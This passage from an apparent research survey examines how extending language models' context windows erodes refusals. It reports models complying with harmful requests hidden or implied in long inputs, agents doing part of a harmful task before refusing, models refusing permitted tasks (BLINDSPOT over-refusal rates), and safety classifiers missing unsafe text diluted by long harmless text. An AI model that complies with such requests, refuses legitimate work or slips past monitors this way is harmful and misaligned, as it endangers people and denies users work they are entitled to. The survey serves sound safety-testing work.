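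The other experiment varied the length of the text. The researchers split 200 long documents into 100-word paragraphs, had GPT-4o mini rate how relevant each paragraph was to the safety issue, and built shorter versions from the most relevant ones. The safety of the Llama models fell continuously as the text grew, while that of the GPT-4o models dropped sharply with the first 500 words and then hardly changed. The experiment does not completely isolate length, because longer versions also contain more relevant text in total. But the added paragraphs were less and less relevant, so the continued decline of the Llama models suggests that length itself affects their safety.

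One possible reason the document's subject matters is that a relevant document makes the model more likely to use related knowledge. In one case, GPT-4o mini listed software attack methods that were not in the document, but it refused the same instruction when there was no document.

A before-and-after test therefore needs more than one kind of long prompt. Random or unrelated padding measures the effect of length but would have understated the problem in GPT-4o. Relevant documents are closer to real use, but a tester who used only those could not tell whether the extended model struggles with long inputs or with harmful subject matter.

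### Multiple-choice tests

LongSafetyBench, which Huang and colleagues introduce in *LongSafety* and also use to score models trained on their data, takes a different approach. It has about 1,000 multiple-choice questions on inputs averaging 41,900 tokens. Some inputs are harmless texts with a misleading or harmful question, some have a harmful passage hidden in them, and some are harmful throughout. Each question typically offers four responses, written by another model to a fixed pattern:

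- a response that misunderstands the task
- a response that fails to find the relevant information
- a response that recognises the danger but is unsafe anyway
- a response that is safe and relevant

The model's choice is the letter it scores highest as the next token. A model gets credit for harm awareness if it picks either of the last two responses, and for a safe response only if it picks the last. Guessing would therefore score 50 per cent for harm awareness and 25 per cent for safe responses. With inputs cut to 32,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B scored 63.0 per cent for harm awareness and 43.2 per cent for safe responses, and Qwen2.5-7B scored 70.5 and 51.4 per cent. The harm awareness scores are only 13.0 and 20.5 percentage points above guessing.

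When Huang and colleagues raised the limit from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B's safe-response score rose from 43.2 to 49.3 per cent, and Qwen2.5-7B's slipped from 51.4 to 49.6. These results don't show that the models are equally safe at all lengths, because the researchers fitted long inputs into 32,000 tokens by removing text from the middle, and in some cases they may have removed the passage that the question depended on.

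The format is useful to developers because it needs no judge, costs little to run, and works even on a model that has finished its long-document training but cannot yet hold a conversation. It also helps to distinguish a model that fails to detect the danger from one that detects it and complies anyway. *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (Ghorbanpour and Fraser, 2025) tested detection more directly by giving three small models numbered lists of sentences and asking which were harmful. The models found a smaller share of the harmful sentences as the lists grew from 600 to 6,000 tokens, and they were generally better at finding those near the beginning. Models may therefore be less safe on long inputs partly because they fail to detect harmful content.

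Multiple-choice tests do not measure what a model would write by itself. A model may choose the safe response from a list and still write an unsafe one without a list, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark does not cover this. The two formats can also rank models differently. In *SafeLawBench* (2025), a safety test based on legal questions, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5-72B did better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet on open questions but not on multiple-choice ones. Multiple-choice scores are useful as a quick check between training stages, but a decision to release a model should be based on the responses it writes.

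### Agents and very long inputs

A model that works as an agent, calling tools over many steps, can fill its window with material that no user typed. Hadeliya and colleagues tested agents with long contexts on 44 harmful tasks from AgentHarm, a benchmark with simulated tools such as a search engine and a social media account. They added up to 200,000 tokens of padding, which was random tokens, fiction, factual text on a related subject or a collection of other tasks. They used the easiest version of each task, with detailed instructions and a hint about which tool to call first, so that any failure would be due to the padding.

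With random padding after the task, refusals rose in GPT-4.1-nano and fell in Grok 4 Fast. GPT-5 refused a very high share of tasks at every length, while DeepSeek-V3.1's refusals dipped slightly at first, then jumped as the input approached the end of its window. GPT-4.1-nano's refusals did not rise steadily. They were lower at 800,000 tokens than at 200,000, although the model's ability to do the tasks was still declining. Testing at a single length could therefore have given a misleading picture of these models. Small changes also mean little, because there were only 44 tasks and each one accounts for more than 2 percentage points of the refusal rate.

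As in the Tsinghua cases, position had an effect. The ability of GPT-4.1-nano and Grok 4 Fast to carry out the tasks declined faster when the padding came after the task description than when it came before. The kind of padding also mattered, at least for GPT-4.1-nano, which performed best with fiction and worst with a collection of other tasks.

Some refusals came after the agent had started work. These were a small share of the total, but long inputs made them relatively more common, especially in Grok 4 Fast. An agent that searches for a victim's address and then declines to send a threat has already done part of the harm. Testers should therefore record what an agent did before it refused.

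*BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Amiri and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of simulated conversations with tool-using agents, averaging 14.7 turns. Its harmless tasks include "safe twins", scenarios that match the risky ones except that the rules permit the action. It counts unsafe actions, correct refusals, unnecessary refusals and runs cut short by technical failure separately. GPT-5.6 Sol had an unsafe completion rate of 2 per cent and an over-refusal rate of 7 per cent. Claude Opus 4.6 was nearly as safe, at 4 per cent, but refused more permitted tasks, at 17 per cent. Mistral Large 3 did badly on both measures, at 58 and 33 per cent, which shows that a model can refuse many permitted tasks and still be unsafe. These results are more recent than the Tsinghua scores, but they do not measure the gap in safety between short and long conversations.

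### Requests that a model has to infer

The models in the Tsinghua benchmark date from 2024 or earlier. For newer models, the most informative comparison of input lengths is *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (Fu, Shahgir and colleagues, 2026). They tested 15 models on 100 harmful requests, which either appeared whole in the input or had to be inferred from several incomplete pieces. In both cases, the input ended with a neutral question. It either had no other text or was padded with text from books to 16,000 or 64,000 tokens.

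| Share of safe responses | Stated, no added text | Stated, 64,000 tokens | Inferred, no added text | Inferred, 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 100% | 85% | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 100% | 81% | 52% |
| GPT-oss-120b | 100% | 98% | 91% | 40% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 100% | 100% | 44% | 60% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | 96% | 35% | 15% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 55% | 27% | 6% |
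| Average of all 15 | 100% | 95% | 56% | 42% |

The inferred scores average three ways of splitting the request. For most of these models, placing a plainly stated request in a long text makes little difference, in marked contrast to the Tsinghua results. The exception is Gemini 3 Flash, which drops 45 points. A developer who tested only stated requests would conclude that Claude Sonnet 4.5 has no long-input safety gap, but its gap on inferred requests is 29 points.

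Most of the safety loss in this experiment comes from the need to infer the request. With no added text, the average model was already 44 points less safe when it had to do so (95 per cent interval 40 to 48). At 64,000 tokens the difference was 53 points (49 to 56), so the extra text seems to make things worse. Fu and colleagues estimated these intervals by resampling whole requests, since results for the same request in different conditions are not independent. A before-and-after test can separate the effect of length from the effect of inference only if it includes a version with no added text.

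The models could mostly work out what the pieces meant. When Fu and colleagues gave GPT-oss-20b harmless requests split in the same way, it reconstructed 95 to 100 per cent of them at 64,000 tokens, but only 40 to 53 per cent of its responses to the harmful ones were safe. When requests appeared whole, the model correctly handled only 75 per cent of the harmless ones at 64,000 tokens, so its 99 per cent safety score on the harmful ones may include some that it overlooked.

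These scores count a response as unsafe only if the judge gave it the top mark of 5 for fulfilling the harmful request. A response with clearly prohibited content that did not quite do what the request asked for could get a 4 and count as safe, so a stricter standard would lower the scores. The scores also depend heavily on reasoning effort. At 64,000 tokens, GPT-oss-120b responded safely to 12 per cent of inferred requests at low effort, 40 per cent at medium and 63 per cent at high. If the extended version of a model reasons for longer by default, this could easily hide any loss of safety from lengthening the window.

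### Checking the judge at every length

A judge that works on short texts may fail on long ones. *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) tested 15 safety classifiers, models that label a text as safe or unsafe, on short unsafe samples placed in harmless text from Wikipedia. On average, the classifiers caught 76 per cent of the samples when the whole text had 256 words and 25 per cent when it had 32,768. When copies of the unsafe sample filled the text instead, the share caught fell only from 85 to 68 per cent, so the main problem is that harmless text dilutes the unsafe part.

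This kind of failure could completely hide a long-input safety gap. If a model's true violation rate were 40 per cent at every length, a judge with these detection rates would measure about 30 per cent on short texts and 10 per cent on long ones, ignoring false alarms, so the model would appear safer on longer inputs.

Some studies of long interactions depend on classifiers of this kind. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) used Llama Guard 4 throughout and found that models gave fewer safe responses as users persisted with a harmful aim. In the tests by Chen, Wu and Hu, the share of unsafe samples that Llama Guard 4 caught fell from 56 to 7 per cent. Missed detections would make the later turns look safer, so they cannot explain the decline in safe responses. False alarms could explain it if the classifier reacts to the hostile conversation rather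 than the latest response. As an initial check, the study of adversarial conversations compared scores based on the whole conversation with scores based on single turns. *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (Chu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) switched from relying on automatic labels to having two people label every response when it varied the length of the harmful material.

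Another solution, which takes less computation, is to keep the long text away from the judge. Fu and colleagues gave their judge only the original request and the model's response. Three judge models gave identical scores to 96 or 97 per cent of responses, although this does not show that people would have agreed with them. This works less well when a response is harmless only in light of the document. For those cases, giving the judge a summary of the document, as the Tsinghua researchers did, is a reasonable compromise. However, they left out the summary when there was no document, so slightly different judges scored their short and long tests.

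Even a good judge distorts low violation rates. Suppose it mislabels 8 per cent of both safe and unsafe responses, roughly as the Tsinghua judge does. A model with a true violation rate of 2 per cent would then have a measured rate of 9.7 per cent, mostly because of false alarms. If the true rate rose to 5 per cent after context extension, the measured rate would be 12.2 per cent. Both measured rates are far too high, but the measured increase of 2.5 points is close to the true increase of 3. A flawed judge therefore distorts comparisons much less than single scores, as long as it errs at the same rates on both models and at both lengths.

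That condition can fail if the extended model refuses in a different style. Hadeliya and colleagues found that their usual judge, GPT-4.1-nano, missed many of GPT-5's refusals because GPT-5 tended to offer a harmless alternative instead of refusing outright. For GPT-5, they switched to a stronger judge with stricter instructions. In a before-and-after test, the new judge would also have to relabel the original model's responses.

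### A checklist for testers

- Fix the prompts before looking at any results, and run all of them on both versions with the same system prompt, sampling settings and reasoning effort. Include some requests that the model has to infer.
- Pair every risky prompt with a harmless one of the same form and length. Report false refusals, and count broken or irrelevant responses separately from refusals.
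- Test at several lengths. At least two should fit inside the old window, one should lie just beyond it and one should be close to the new limit. Use both relevant documents and unrelated padding.
- Put the instruction before the document in one run and after it in another, and report the two violation rates separately.
- Have people label a sample of responses from each version at each length, and compare their labels with the judge's. If the judge's error rate differs between the cells of the four-cell table, correct for it or change the judge and label everything again.
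- Publish all four cells with margins of error, and mark the lengths at which the old model has no score.

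## Whether to lengthen the window before or after safety training

A developer can extend a base model's context window before safety training, extend a model that already refuses harmful requests, or alternate between long-context and short-context training several times. No published experiment seems to compare these orders on the same model, but the published recipes show the drawbacks of each and where it puts refusals at risk. Extending first looks safest for a developer who can run all of post-training (SFT, preference optimisation and reinforcement learning), because the model has not yet learned refusals that training on long documents could erode. The main risk of that order is that the model will be less safe on long inputs, since most of the safety training that follows uses short prompts.

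### Extending first

Developers usually lengthen the window before safety training, which is part of post-training. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025) treats context extension as part of mid-training, the phase between general pre-training and post-training. Ettinger and colleagues extended Olmo 3 to about 65,000 tokens before post-training, and the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes the same order for a 64,000-token window. This order requires a base model and a full set of post-training data, and the developer has to repeat post-training after any later extension of the base model.

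Alibaba lengthened the context window of Qwen2.5-Turbo, a commercial model, before fine-tuning it. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) describes extending the window to 262,144 tokens in four steps during pre-training. The first stage of supervised fine-tuning then used only examples of up to 32,768 tokens, and the second mixed these with examples of up to 262,144. Reinforcement learning used only short prompts because it takes a lot of compute on long inputs and because few reward models (models that score responses during training) give suitable scores for long tasks.

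The second reason is a particular problem for safety. A reward model that cannot judge an ordinary answer about a long document is unlikely to judge a harmful one well. The safety classifiers in the LongGuard tests also missed most of the unsafe text in long inputs.

Alibaba lists harmlessness among the criteria for the reward model used in the last training stage, online reinforcement learning. It does not mention safety among its main improvements to the supervised fine-tuning data, though that data may still have included safety examples. The only safety scores in the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* are for the reward model, which got 92.7 on the safety part of a standard test. The Qwen team found that reward model scores on such tests do not accurately predict how good the resulting language model will be. The report gives no violation rate for Qwen2.5-Turbo at any input length.

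Extending the window first can still put refusals at risk, as in the case of Apertus 1.5, an open Swiss model. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports that the developers extended the window to 262,000 tokens and then ran SFT on sequences of 16,384 tokens. The 3.7 million examples in that stage included 13,765 from a safety dataset. The short sequences damaged the model's ability to find information in long texts, so the developers added a round of long-input SFT. They followed it with reinforcement learning, DPO and a final stage based on a written charter. The long-input SFT therefore came after at least some of the safety data, and could have weakened the refusals the model had learned from it.

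In *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages*, Otroshi Shahreza (2026) tested the published Apertus checkpoints from successive training stages and found that post-training did not consistently improve safety. The main tests asked the model to reveal personal details from three records in its system prompt, so they compare stages but not input lengths. Technical reports that give both the order of the stages and safety scores by input length are hard to find, even from 2026.

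The Phoenix-VL 1.5 Medium developers also ran SFT after the extension, adding about 10 per cent of pre-training data to the mixture. The *Phoenix-VL 1.5 Medium Technical Report* (2026) gives "safety retention" as one reason for the addition. Pre-training text contains few refusals, so any benefit would presumably come from limiting how much the model changes.

### Extending a model that already refuses

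Lengthening the window after safety training is much cheaper. It may also be the only option for developers who work with a released model, because they rarely have the data used to train it to refuse.

In *From 128K to 4M*, Xu, Ping and colleagues (2025) started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has a 128,000-token window, and produced three versions of UltraLong-8B, with windows of 1, 2 and 4 million tokens. Each version needed only 1 billion tokens of continued pre-training, which took between 5 and 13 hours on 256 GPUs. Supervised fine-tuning on 100,000 examples took another half hour.

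The SFT examples were all shorter than 8,000 tokens and covered general instructions, mathematics and programming. Xu and colleagues list no safety dataset and did no preference optimisation. Some of the general data came from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT, so that data may have contained a few refusals by chance.

The original model averaged 61.5 on five standard tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming, and the three extended versions averaged between 61.0 and 62.5. These scores alone show no damage. Xu and colleagues published no safety results and write that their work "does not address safety alignment". UltraLong-8B presumably kept some of Llama's refusals, but no published result shows how many.

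The extended model's behaviour on very long inputs is even less certain. Meta's safety training was for a window of 128,000 tokens, and a window of 4 million leaves far more room for attacks that fill the prompt with invented exchanges.

UltraLong-8B would be a good model for testing safety erosion. The original model already accepts prompts of up to 128,000 tokens, so testers could measure erosion on long inputs directly. They should stop somewhat short of that limit, though, because Xu and colleagues saw the original model's performance decline near it.

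AMD's Instella-Long also began as an aligned model, but its developers repeated the preference training after the extension. They extended the 3-billion-parameter Instella-3B-Instruct from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens, using 40 billion tokens of long and short text. They then ran SFT on 1 billion tokens and DPO on the same preference data as before, with a limit of 2,000 tokens. *Instella* (2025) gives scores for the original model and the finished long one:

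| Test | Instella-3B-Instruct | Instella-Long |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge (MMLU) | 58.9 | 57.4 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 71.4 | 68.8 |
| Truthfulness (TruthfulQA) | 55.5 | 55.5 |
| Toxicity (ToxiGen, lower is better) | 57.0 | 42.3 |
| Social bias (CrowS-Pairs) | 58.9 | 60.1 |

Toxicity fell by a large amount, which shows that a model can be less toxic after this whole sequence than before it. The scores do not show the effect of the extension alone, because SFT and a second round of DPO also came between the two measurements. The second round of DPO could have hidden any increase in toxicity that the extension caused. On CrowS-Pairs, the move from 58.9 to 60.1 would be slightly worse under the test's usual scoring, where 50 means no preference for stereotypes, though the developers count it as a slight improvement. None of these tests measures whether the model refuses harmful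 requests.

### Alternating between long and short training

Training on shorter sequences can undo a model's ability to use very long ones. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) reports that the RULER score of a model with a million-token window, measured at a million tokens, fell from 79.9 to 33.0 after training on 25 billion tokens at a length of 256,000. Training on a further 9 billion tokens of long data raised the score to 81.0. Developers therefore have a good reason to put long training last, but they have an equally good reason to put safety training last, so that later training can't erode it. One way to deal with this conflict is to alternate between the two.

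The Chinese company MiniMax used five alternating stages to post-train MiniMax-Text-01, after extending its window to a million tokens in pre-training:

| Stage | Training | Maximum length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | SFT | 8,192 |
| 2 | SFT, half of the prompts long | 1,032,192 |
| 3 | DPO | 8,192 |
| 4 | DPO, long data only | 1,032,192 |
| 5 | Online reinforcement learning | 8,192 |

MiniMax included safety data in both SFT and reinforcement learning, in which it includes DPO. The risky prompts in this data included prompts written for particular kinds of harm, real questions from the web, and variations on known attacks. A separate reward model for harmlessness helped produce the safe responses. MiniMax does not say how long the risky prompts were or which of the five stages contained them.

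If most of these prompts were short, the model's refusals on long inputs would depend on what carried over from short ones. Stage 4 could have trained such refusals directly, since MiniMax used preference training on long inputs there, which Alibaba avoided. MiniMax chose DPO partly because preference pairs for long inputs are easy to construct. The training would help with refusals only if some of the long pairs contained risky requests.

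MiniMax published a single safety score from its own tests, 90.9, compared with 85.4 for the November 2024 version of GPT-4o and 92.9 for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It did not break the score down by input length or training stage, so we can't tell whether alternating helped. A practical drawback of alternating is that each additional stage produces another checkpoint to test, and the long stages take a lot of compute.

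NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano Omni, a model for text, images, audio and video, went through supervised fine-tuning in stages with increasingly long sequences. *Nemotron 3 Nano Omni* (2026) reports that safety data was added at the stage with sequences of 49,152 tokens. The next stage used longer inputs and 34 billion tokens of data, about 91 per cent of it long visual material. The paper lists no safety category in the data for that stage, although the 63,000 ordinary text examples may have included some safety data. A developer who copies this order should compare the model's refusals before and after the last long stage.

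The two kinds of training can also happen at the same time. The *Sigma-MoE-Tiny Technical Report* (2025) describes a model whose window grew from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens during post-training, on examples of long step-by-step reasoning. The maximum length rose from 16,384 to 32,768 and then 131,072 tokens, before returning to 32,768 for the last stage. This approach avoids a separate round of continued pre-training, but testers would be unable to tell whether any loss of refusals came from the longer window or the reasoning data. Fine-tuning on long reasoning has weakened refusals in other models even without context extension.

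### Does preference training on short prompts carry over to long ones?

Both Qwen2.5-Turbo and Instella-Long relied on short preference data. If the effects of training on short data carry over to long inputs, developers can finish with safety training on short examples, which takes little compute, and avoid most of the conflict over whether safety training or long-context training should come last.

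The most direct evidence comes from Yang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Qwen2.5-1M Technical Report*. They trained three long-window models on preference pairs of up to 8,192 tokens and tested them before and after with LongBench-Chat, which scores responses to questions about long documents:

| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M | 7.32 | 8.08 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct-1M | 8.56 | 8.76 |
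| Qwen2.5-Turbo | 7.60 | 8.34 |

All three models improved, although the 14-billion-parameter model gained only 0.2 points. Similarly, *Instella* reports that DPO on short data continued to improve performance on long tasks. In *Apertus 1.5*, both preference training and reinforcement learning raised long-input scores without long documents.

These results measure the general quality of responses, so they are weak evidence about refusals. Yang and colleagues reused the pairs from the offline stage of other Qwen2.5 models. According to the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report*, that stage focused on mathematics, programming, instruction following and logical reasoning, and harmlessness was added only during online reinforcement learning. The best-known evidence for transfer may therefore rest on pairs with little or no safety data.

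A model that has learned to write clearer answers can do so for almost any long document, but to refuse a harmful request it must first recognise it, and the request may be thousands of tokens back or spread over several passages. Short safety pairs train the model to refuse requests it has recognised, but give it little practice at finding them in a long text. Training for helpfulness could even make the model more willing to comply.

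The available results suggest that safety training on short text transfers only partly to long contexts. In tests by Fu and colleagues, added text barely reduced the safety of most of the recent models when harmful requests were stated plainly, but reduced it more when the models had to infer the request. The result for plainly stated requests would fit good transfer from short training, but some of these models may also have been trained on long safety examples.

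Older models did worse even on moderately long inputs. On the Tsinghua benchmark, Qwen2.5-7B was much less safe with the document than without it, even allowing for the long test's stricter scoring. An average-length case fits within 8,192 tokens, so a high length limit on the preference data evidently does not guarantee safety up to that length. The LongSafety training experiments support this, since long safety examples worked better than short ones.

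Researchers could measure transfer directly by adding safety pairs to the short preference training and testing the model before and after on short and long risky prompts. With V as the violation rate again, the share of the improvement that carries over is

transfer = [V(before, long) − V(after, long)] / [V(before, short) − V(after, short)]

Suppose, as an invented example, that safety training on short prompts lowers violations from 30 to 5 per cent on short prompts and from 40 to 30 per cent on long ones. The transfer is then 10/25, or 0.4, so less than half of the benefit reaches long inputs. Someone who tested only long prompts would see an improvement and could easily conclude that training on short prompts was enough.

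Researchers could run part of this test on the Apertus checkpoints without any new training. They could give the same risky prompts, at several lengths, to the versions from before and after DPO and measure how much that stage changed refusals on long inputs. The result would be most informative about transfer if the DPO data included risky prompts.

### Choosing an order

A developer with a base model and a full set of post-training data should probably lengthen the context window before safety training. The supervised fine-tuning on long inputs that follows should include safety data, because this stage directly trains the model how to respond and comes late enough to undo refusal behavior it learned earlier. If the last training stage uses only short prompts, the developer should test refusals on long prompts before and after that stage.

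A developer who lengthens an aligned model's context window should assume that the model may stop refusing some requests it used to refuse, and should plan a new round of safety training. If the original preference data is available, the simplest approach is to repeat the preference training, as the Instella developers did. Otherwise the developer needs a new safety dataset.

Testing between stages can go wrong for technical reasons. When the Apertus developers converted checkpoints for evaluation, the software dropped the settings that rescale the position encoding without warning, so the converted models did worse than the originals. The same mistake in a safety test could look like erosion of safety training or create a false gap on long inputs. Testers should check these settings before they compare refusals.

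Developers could also start safety training earlier. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) reports that models which learned safe behaviour before SFT largely kept it after SFT on general data with no safety examples. Early safety training might also protect refusals during long-input SFT, but the experiment tested ordinary SFT and reinforcement learning, not context extension. The early data also needs care. When the Apertus developers repeated a small set of instruction data five times before extending the window, benchmark scores rose but safety got worse because the model overfitted to the few refusals in the set.

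## How much short, long and safety data to mix

After choosing the order of the training stages, a developer has to decide what data to use in each one. "Ten per cent safety data" can mean a tenth of the examples or a tenth of the tokens, and it can refer to the continued pre-training on long documents or to the SFT that follows. With long inputs, the amount of safety data can differ by a factor of a hundred or more depending on which meaning is used.

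No published experiment appears to have varied the share of safety data during context extension and measured the effect on refusals. Some experiments varied the share of long text and measured capabilities. Others varied the share of safety data in ordinary fine-tuning on short examples and measured safety. Developers can use ratios from either kind of experiment only as a starting point for their own trials.

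### Examples, tokens and loss

Suppose a developer adds one 200-token safety example for every long document of 40,900 tokens, the average length of the training examples in Huang and colleagues' *LongSafety*. Safety data then makes up half of the examples but only about 0.5 per cent of the tokens. To reach 10 per cent of the tokens, the developer would need about 23 safety examples per document.

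Many of those tokens may have no direct effect on the weights. Training reduces the loss, which measures how badly the model predicted the tokens. In continued pre-training, every token counts towards the loss. In SFT, developers usually leave out the prompt, so only the response tokens count. Suppose the response makes up 150 of the safety example's 200 tokens, and the long example asks a question about a document. Suppose also that the long example's response is 740 tokens, the average for long examples in Llama 3's SFT data.

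| How the safety data is counted | Safety share |
|---|---|
| Examples | 50% |
| All tokens | 0.5% |
| Tokens in the loss, if the whole long document counts | 0.4% |
| Tokens in the loss, if only responses count | 17% |
| Weight in the loss, if every example counts equally | 50% |

The last row describes the method in *LongAlign* (2024), which divides the loss on each response by its number of tokens, so that a short refusal has as much weight as a long answer. *LongWriter* (2024), which trained models to write very long texts, averaged over tokens instead because equal weighting gave worse long outputs. A developer who copies token averaging reduces the weight of short refusals, even with the same training examples. The length of the refusals also matters, since using a bare refusal of 15 tokens as the safety response would reduce its share of the response tokens from 17 to 2 per cent.

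Even the share of the loss is only a rough guide, because a model that already refuses a prompt with near certainty has almost no loss on that example and learns very little from it.

The proportion of short data in a mix can depend heavily on whether it is measured in tokens or sequences. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes NVIDIA's context extension, in which each training step processed about 25 million tokens, either as 24 sequences of a million tokens or as 6,144 sequences of 4,096. The short sequences took up 8 per cent of the steps, so they supplied 8 per cent of the tokens but about 96 per cent of the sequences.

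### Long and short text during the extension

Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2024) ran the most systematic trials for *How to Train Long-Context Language Models (Effectively)*, the paper that introduced ProLong. They trained the Llama-3-8B base model on 5 billion tokens in each trial, varying the share of long text. Scores on short tasks fell steadily as the share of long text rose. Scores on long tasks were best with 60 per cent long text and 40 per cent short, and training on long text alone made them worse.

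Some of this harm appeared only after SFT. Before SFT, more long text seemed to help the model retrieve information, but after SFT the same models did much worse. Gao and colleagues suspect that a model specialised in long text is a poor starting point for ordinary SFT. The case for evaluating after SFT is even stronger for safety, since a base model has few refusals to measure.

The choice of short text also mattered. At the same 60/40 split, average scores on short tasks ranged from 63.0 with educational web pages to 65.5 with a broader mixture, compared with 66.0 for the original model. This 2.5-point range is larger than the 1.7-point difference between ratios in early trials of Olmo 3, where Ettinger and colleagues found that scores fell by 2.5 points with 66 per cent long text and by 0.8 points with 34 per cent.

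Other developers chose different mixes. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) reports that training only on sequences of 512,000 tokens slightly lowered scores on short-context tests, while adding sequences of 4,000 tokens improved scores on both short-context and long-context tests. For Nemotron 3 Ultra, NVIDIA put solved maths and programming tasks only in the short sequences, because this best preserved short-context scores. It used the same blend for the models in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026).

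Short text may not always be necessary. *Training Long-Context Vision-Language Models Effectively with Generalization Beyond 128K Context* (2026) describes a model for text and images whose score on short tasks fell by only one point, from 66.5 to 65.5, after training on long documents alone. Adding 20 per cent short data prevented this loss but lowered the score on long documents by two points. The long data consisted of questions and answers, which may have kept the model following instructions. Results can also fail to carry over between models. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* says that its developers tried to reproduce the Olmo 3 mix and did not get the reported gains.

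All of these comparisons measured capabilities. They suggest that short text preserves the abilities it trains, and web pages and mathematics do very little to train refusal.

A small amount of instruction data might protect refusals better than a large amount of ordinary short text. In *Priming* (not to be confused with *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training*), Chattopadhyay, Nunez and colleagues (2026) converted Qwen3 models into hybrids by replacing some attention layers with recurrent layers that have a fixed-size memory. They then trained the hybrids on 28 billion tokens at a context length of 128,000 tokens. Including less than 0.2 per cent instruction data kept the models from losing short-task ability.

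That share, 0.2 per cent of 28 billion tokens, is 56 million tokens, enough for 280,000 examples of 200 tokens each. A developer extending the context window of an aligned model could fit a complete safety dataset into the same share. The finding is about capabilities, so it is unknown whether this would preserve refusals.

When mixing documents and conversations in their recipe for reasoning models, Chattopadhyay and colleagues counted every document token towards the loss, but only the responses in conversations. They also used different end markers for the two, since otherwise the model might write document-like text instead of answering.

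The same recipe contains a step that could remove most of the safety data by accident. To get enough long samples, the developers raised the sampling probability of sources with long examples. If source i originally has probability p_i and average length L_i, its new probability is

ρ_i = p_i · L_i / Σ_j (p_j · L_j)

Suppose a developer applied this formula to a mix in which 10 per cent of the examples were safety examples of 200 tokens and the rest averaged 20,000 tokens. Safety examples would fall to about 0.1 per cent of the samples drawn. A developer who uses length weighting should exempt the safety data from it.

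### Long and short examples in SFT

Meta found that training Llama 3 only on short SFT examples badly damaged the long-input abilities it had gained in pre-training. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that adding 0.1 per cent long examples gave the best balance between short and long tasks. Meta chose this share for capabilities, not for safety. The final helpfulness data had about the same share of long examples. They averaged 38,136 tokens each, so they made up about 5 per cent of the tokens, but only 0.26 per cent of the tokens in final responses.

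By the same logic, long text probably made up almost all of the tokens in MiniMax's second SFT stage, even though only half of the prompts were long.

The sequence length used in SFT can matter even when most examples are short. More than 95 per cent of Chattopadhyay and colleagues' SFT samples had fewer than 32,000 tokens. For the 8-billion-parameter models, SFT at a length of 32,000 tokens lowered long-input performance by 3 to 6 per cent. SFT at 128,000 restored it but lowered scores on short maths, coding and knowledge tests by 2 to 2.5 per cent. The developers averaged the two versions' weights to make the final model. The 32-billion-parameter models did no worse on short tasks after SFT at 128,000. The SFT data included examples of refusals, but these losses are again in capabilities.

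Zheng and colleagues varied the ratio itself, mixing the long examples of ChatQA2 with the short conversations of UltraChat in eleven proportions. They repeated their test with false statements at each ratio. Averaged over technology, celebrities and sport, the results at seven of the ratios were:

| Long share of SFT data | 0% | 10% | 20% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
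| False statements resisted | 67% | 61% | 51% | 58% | 51% | 49% | 42% |

Of the 25 points lost between the two extremes, 16 were lost with the first 20 per cent of long data. The recovery at 40 per cent shows that single figures are noisy, but the overall pattern suggests that even a fairly small share of long examples makes a model rely on its prompt much more. The best ratio also depended on the task, with an even split scoring highest on GSM8K and long data alone scoring highest on MMLU.

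Zheng and colleagues describe these ratios as shares of the data, which could mean shares of examples or of tokens. An even split by examples would be about 94 per cent long by tokens, while an even split by tokens would mean that only about 6 per cent of the examples were long. Anyone copying the even split would need to know which measure they used.

This experiment did not measure safety, so a developer would have to test refusals separately at each ratio.

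### How much safety data

Meta measured safety when it varied the ratio of safety data to helpfulness data in Llama 3's SFT. The 8-billion-parameter model needed a higher proportion of safety data than the 70-billion-parameter model to reach comparable safety. The larger model was also better at telling harmful prompts from borderline ones, so it achieved a better combination of violation rate and false refusal rate. Meta therefore used different safety mixes for different model sizes. It also concluded that the quality of safety data mattered more than quantity.

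Fang, Zhou and Chen (2026), in *GR-SAP*, show how much quality can matter. They fine-tuned four chat models on five tasks, including school mathematics and medical questions, and replaced a tenth of the examples with safety data from different sources. A safety classifier then labelled the responses to risky prompts. These are the average shares that it flagged as unsafe:

| Source of the safety data | Llama 3 8B | OLMo 2 7B | Qwen2.5 7B | Mistral 7B |
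|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.3% | 1.0% | 16.4% | 45.5% |
| BeaverTails (public dataset) | 31.6% | 14.0% | 42.2% | 43.4% |
| Aegis (public dataset) | 3.6% | 2.5% | 11.8% | 12.8% |
| The model's own examples, corrected | 0.6% | 0.5% | 10.7% | 13.7% |

With the proportion of safety data fixed at a tenth, Llama 3's rate ranged from 0.6 to 31.6 per cent depending on the dataset. Training with BeaverTails left three of the models much less safe than training with no safety data, which Fang and colleagues attribute to noisy or low-quality examples.

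The best results mostly came from examples each model wrote itself. Fang and colleagues prompted the model to produce risky requests and answer them, then used a classifier to find unsafe answers and replaced these with safe ones. Most of the improvement came from these corrections. With the uncorrected examples, Llama 3's rate was 5.9 per cent, hardly better than with no examples. This fits the point about loss, because the corrected examples are the ones the model still had something to learn from.

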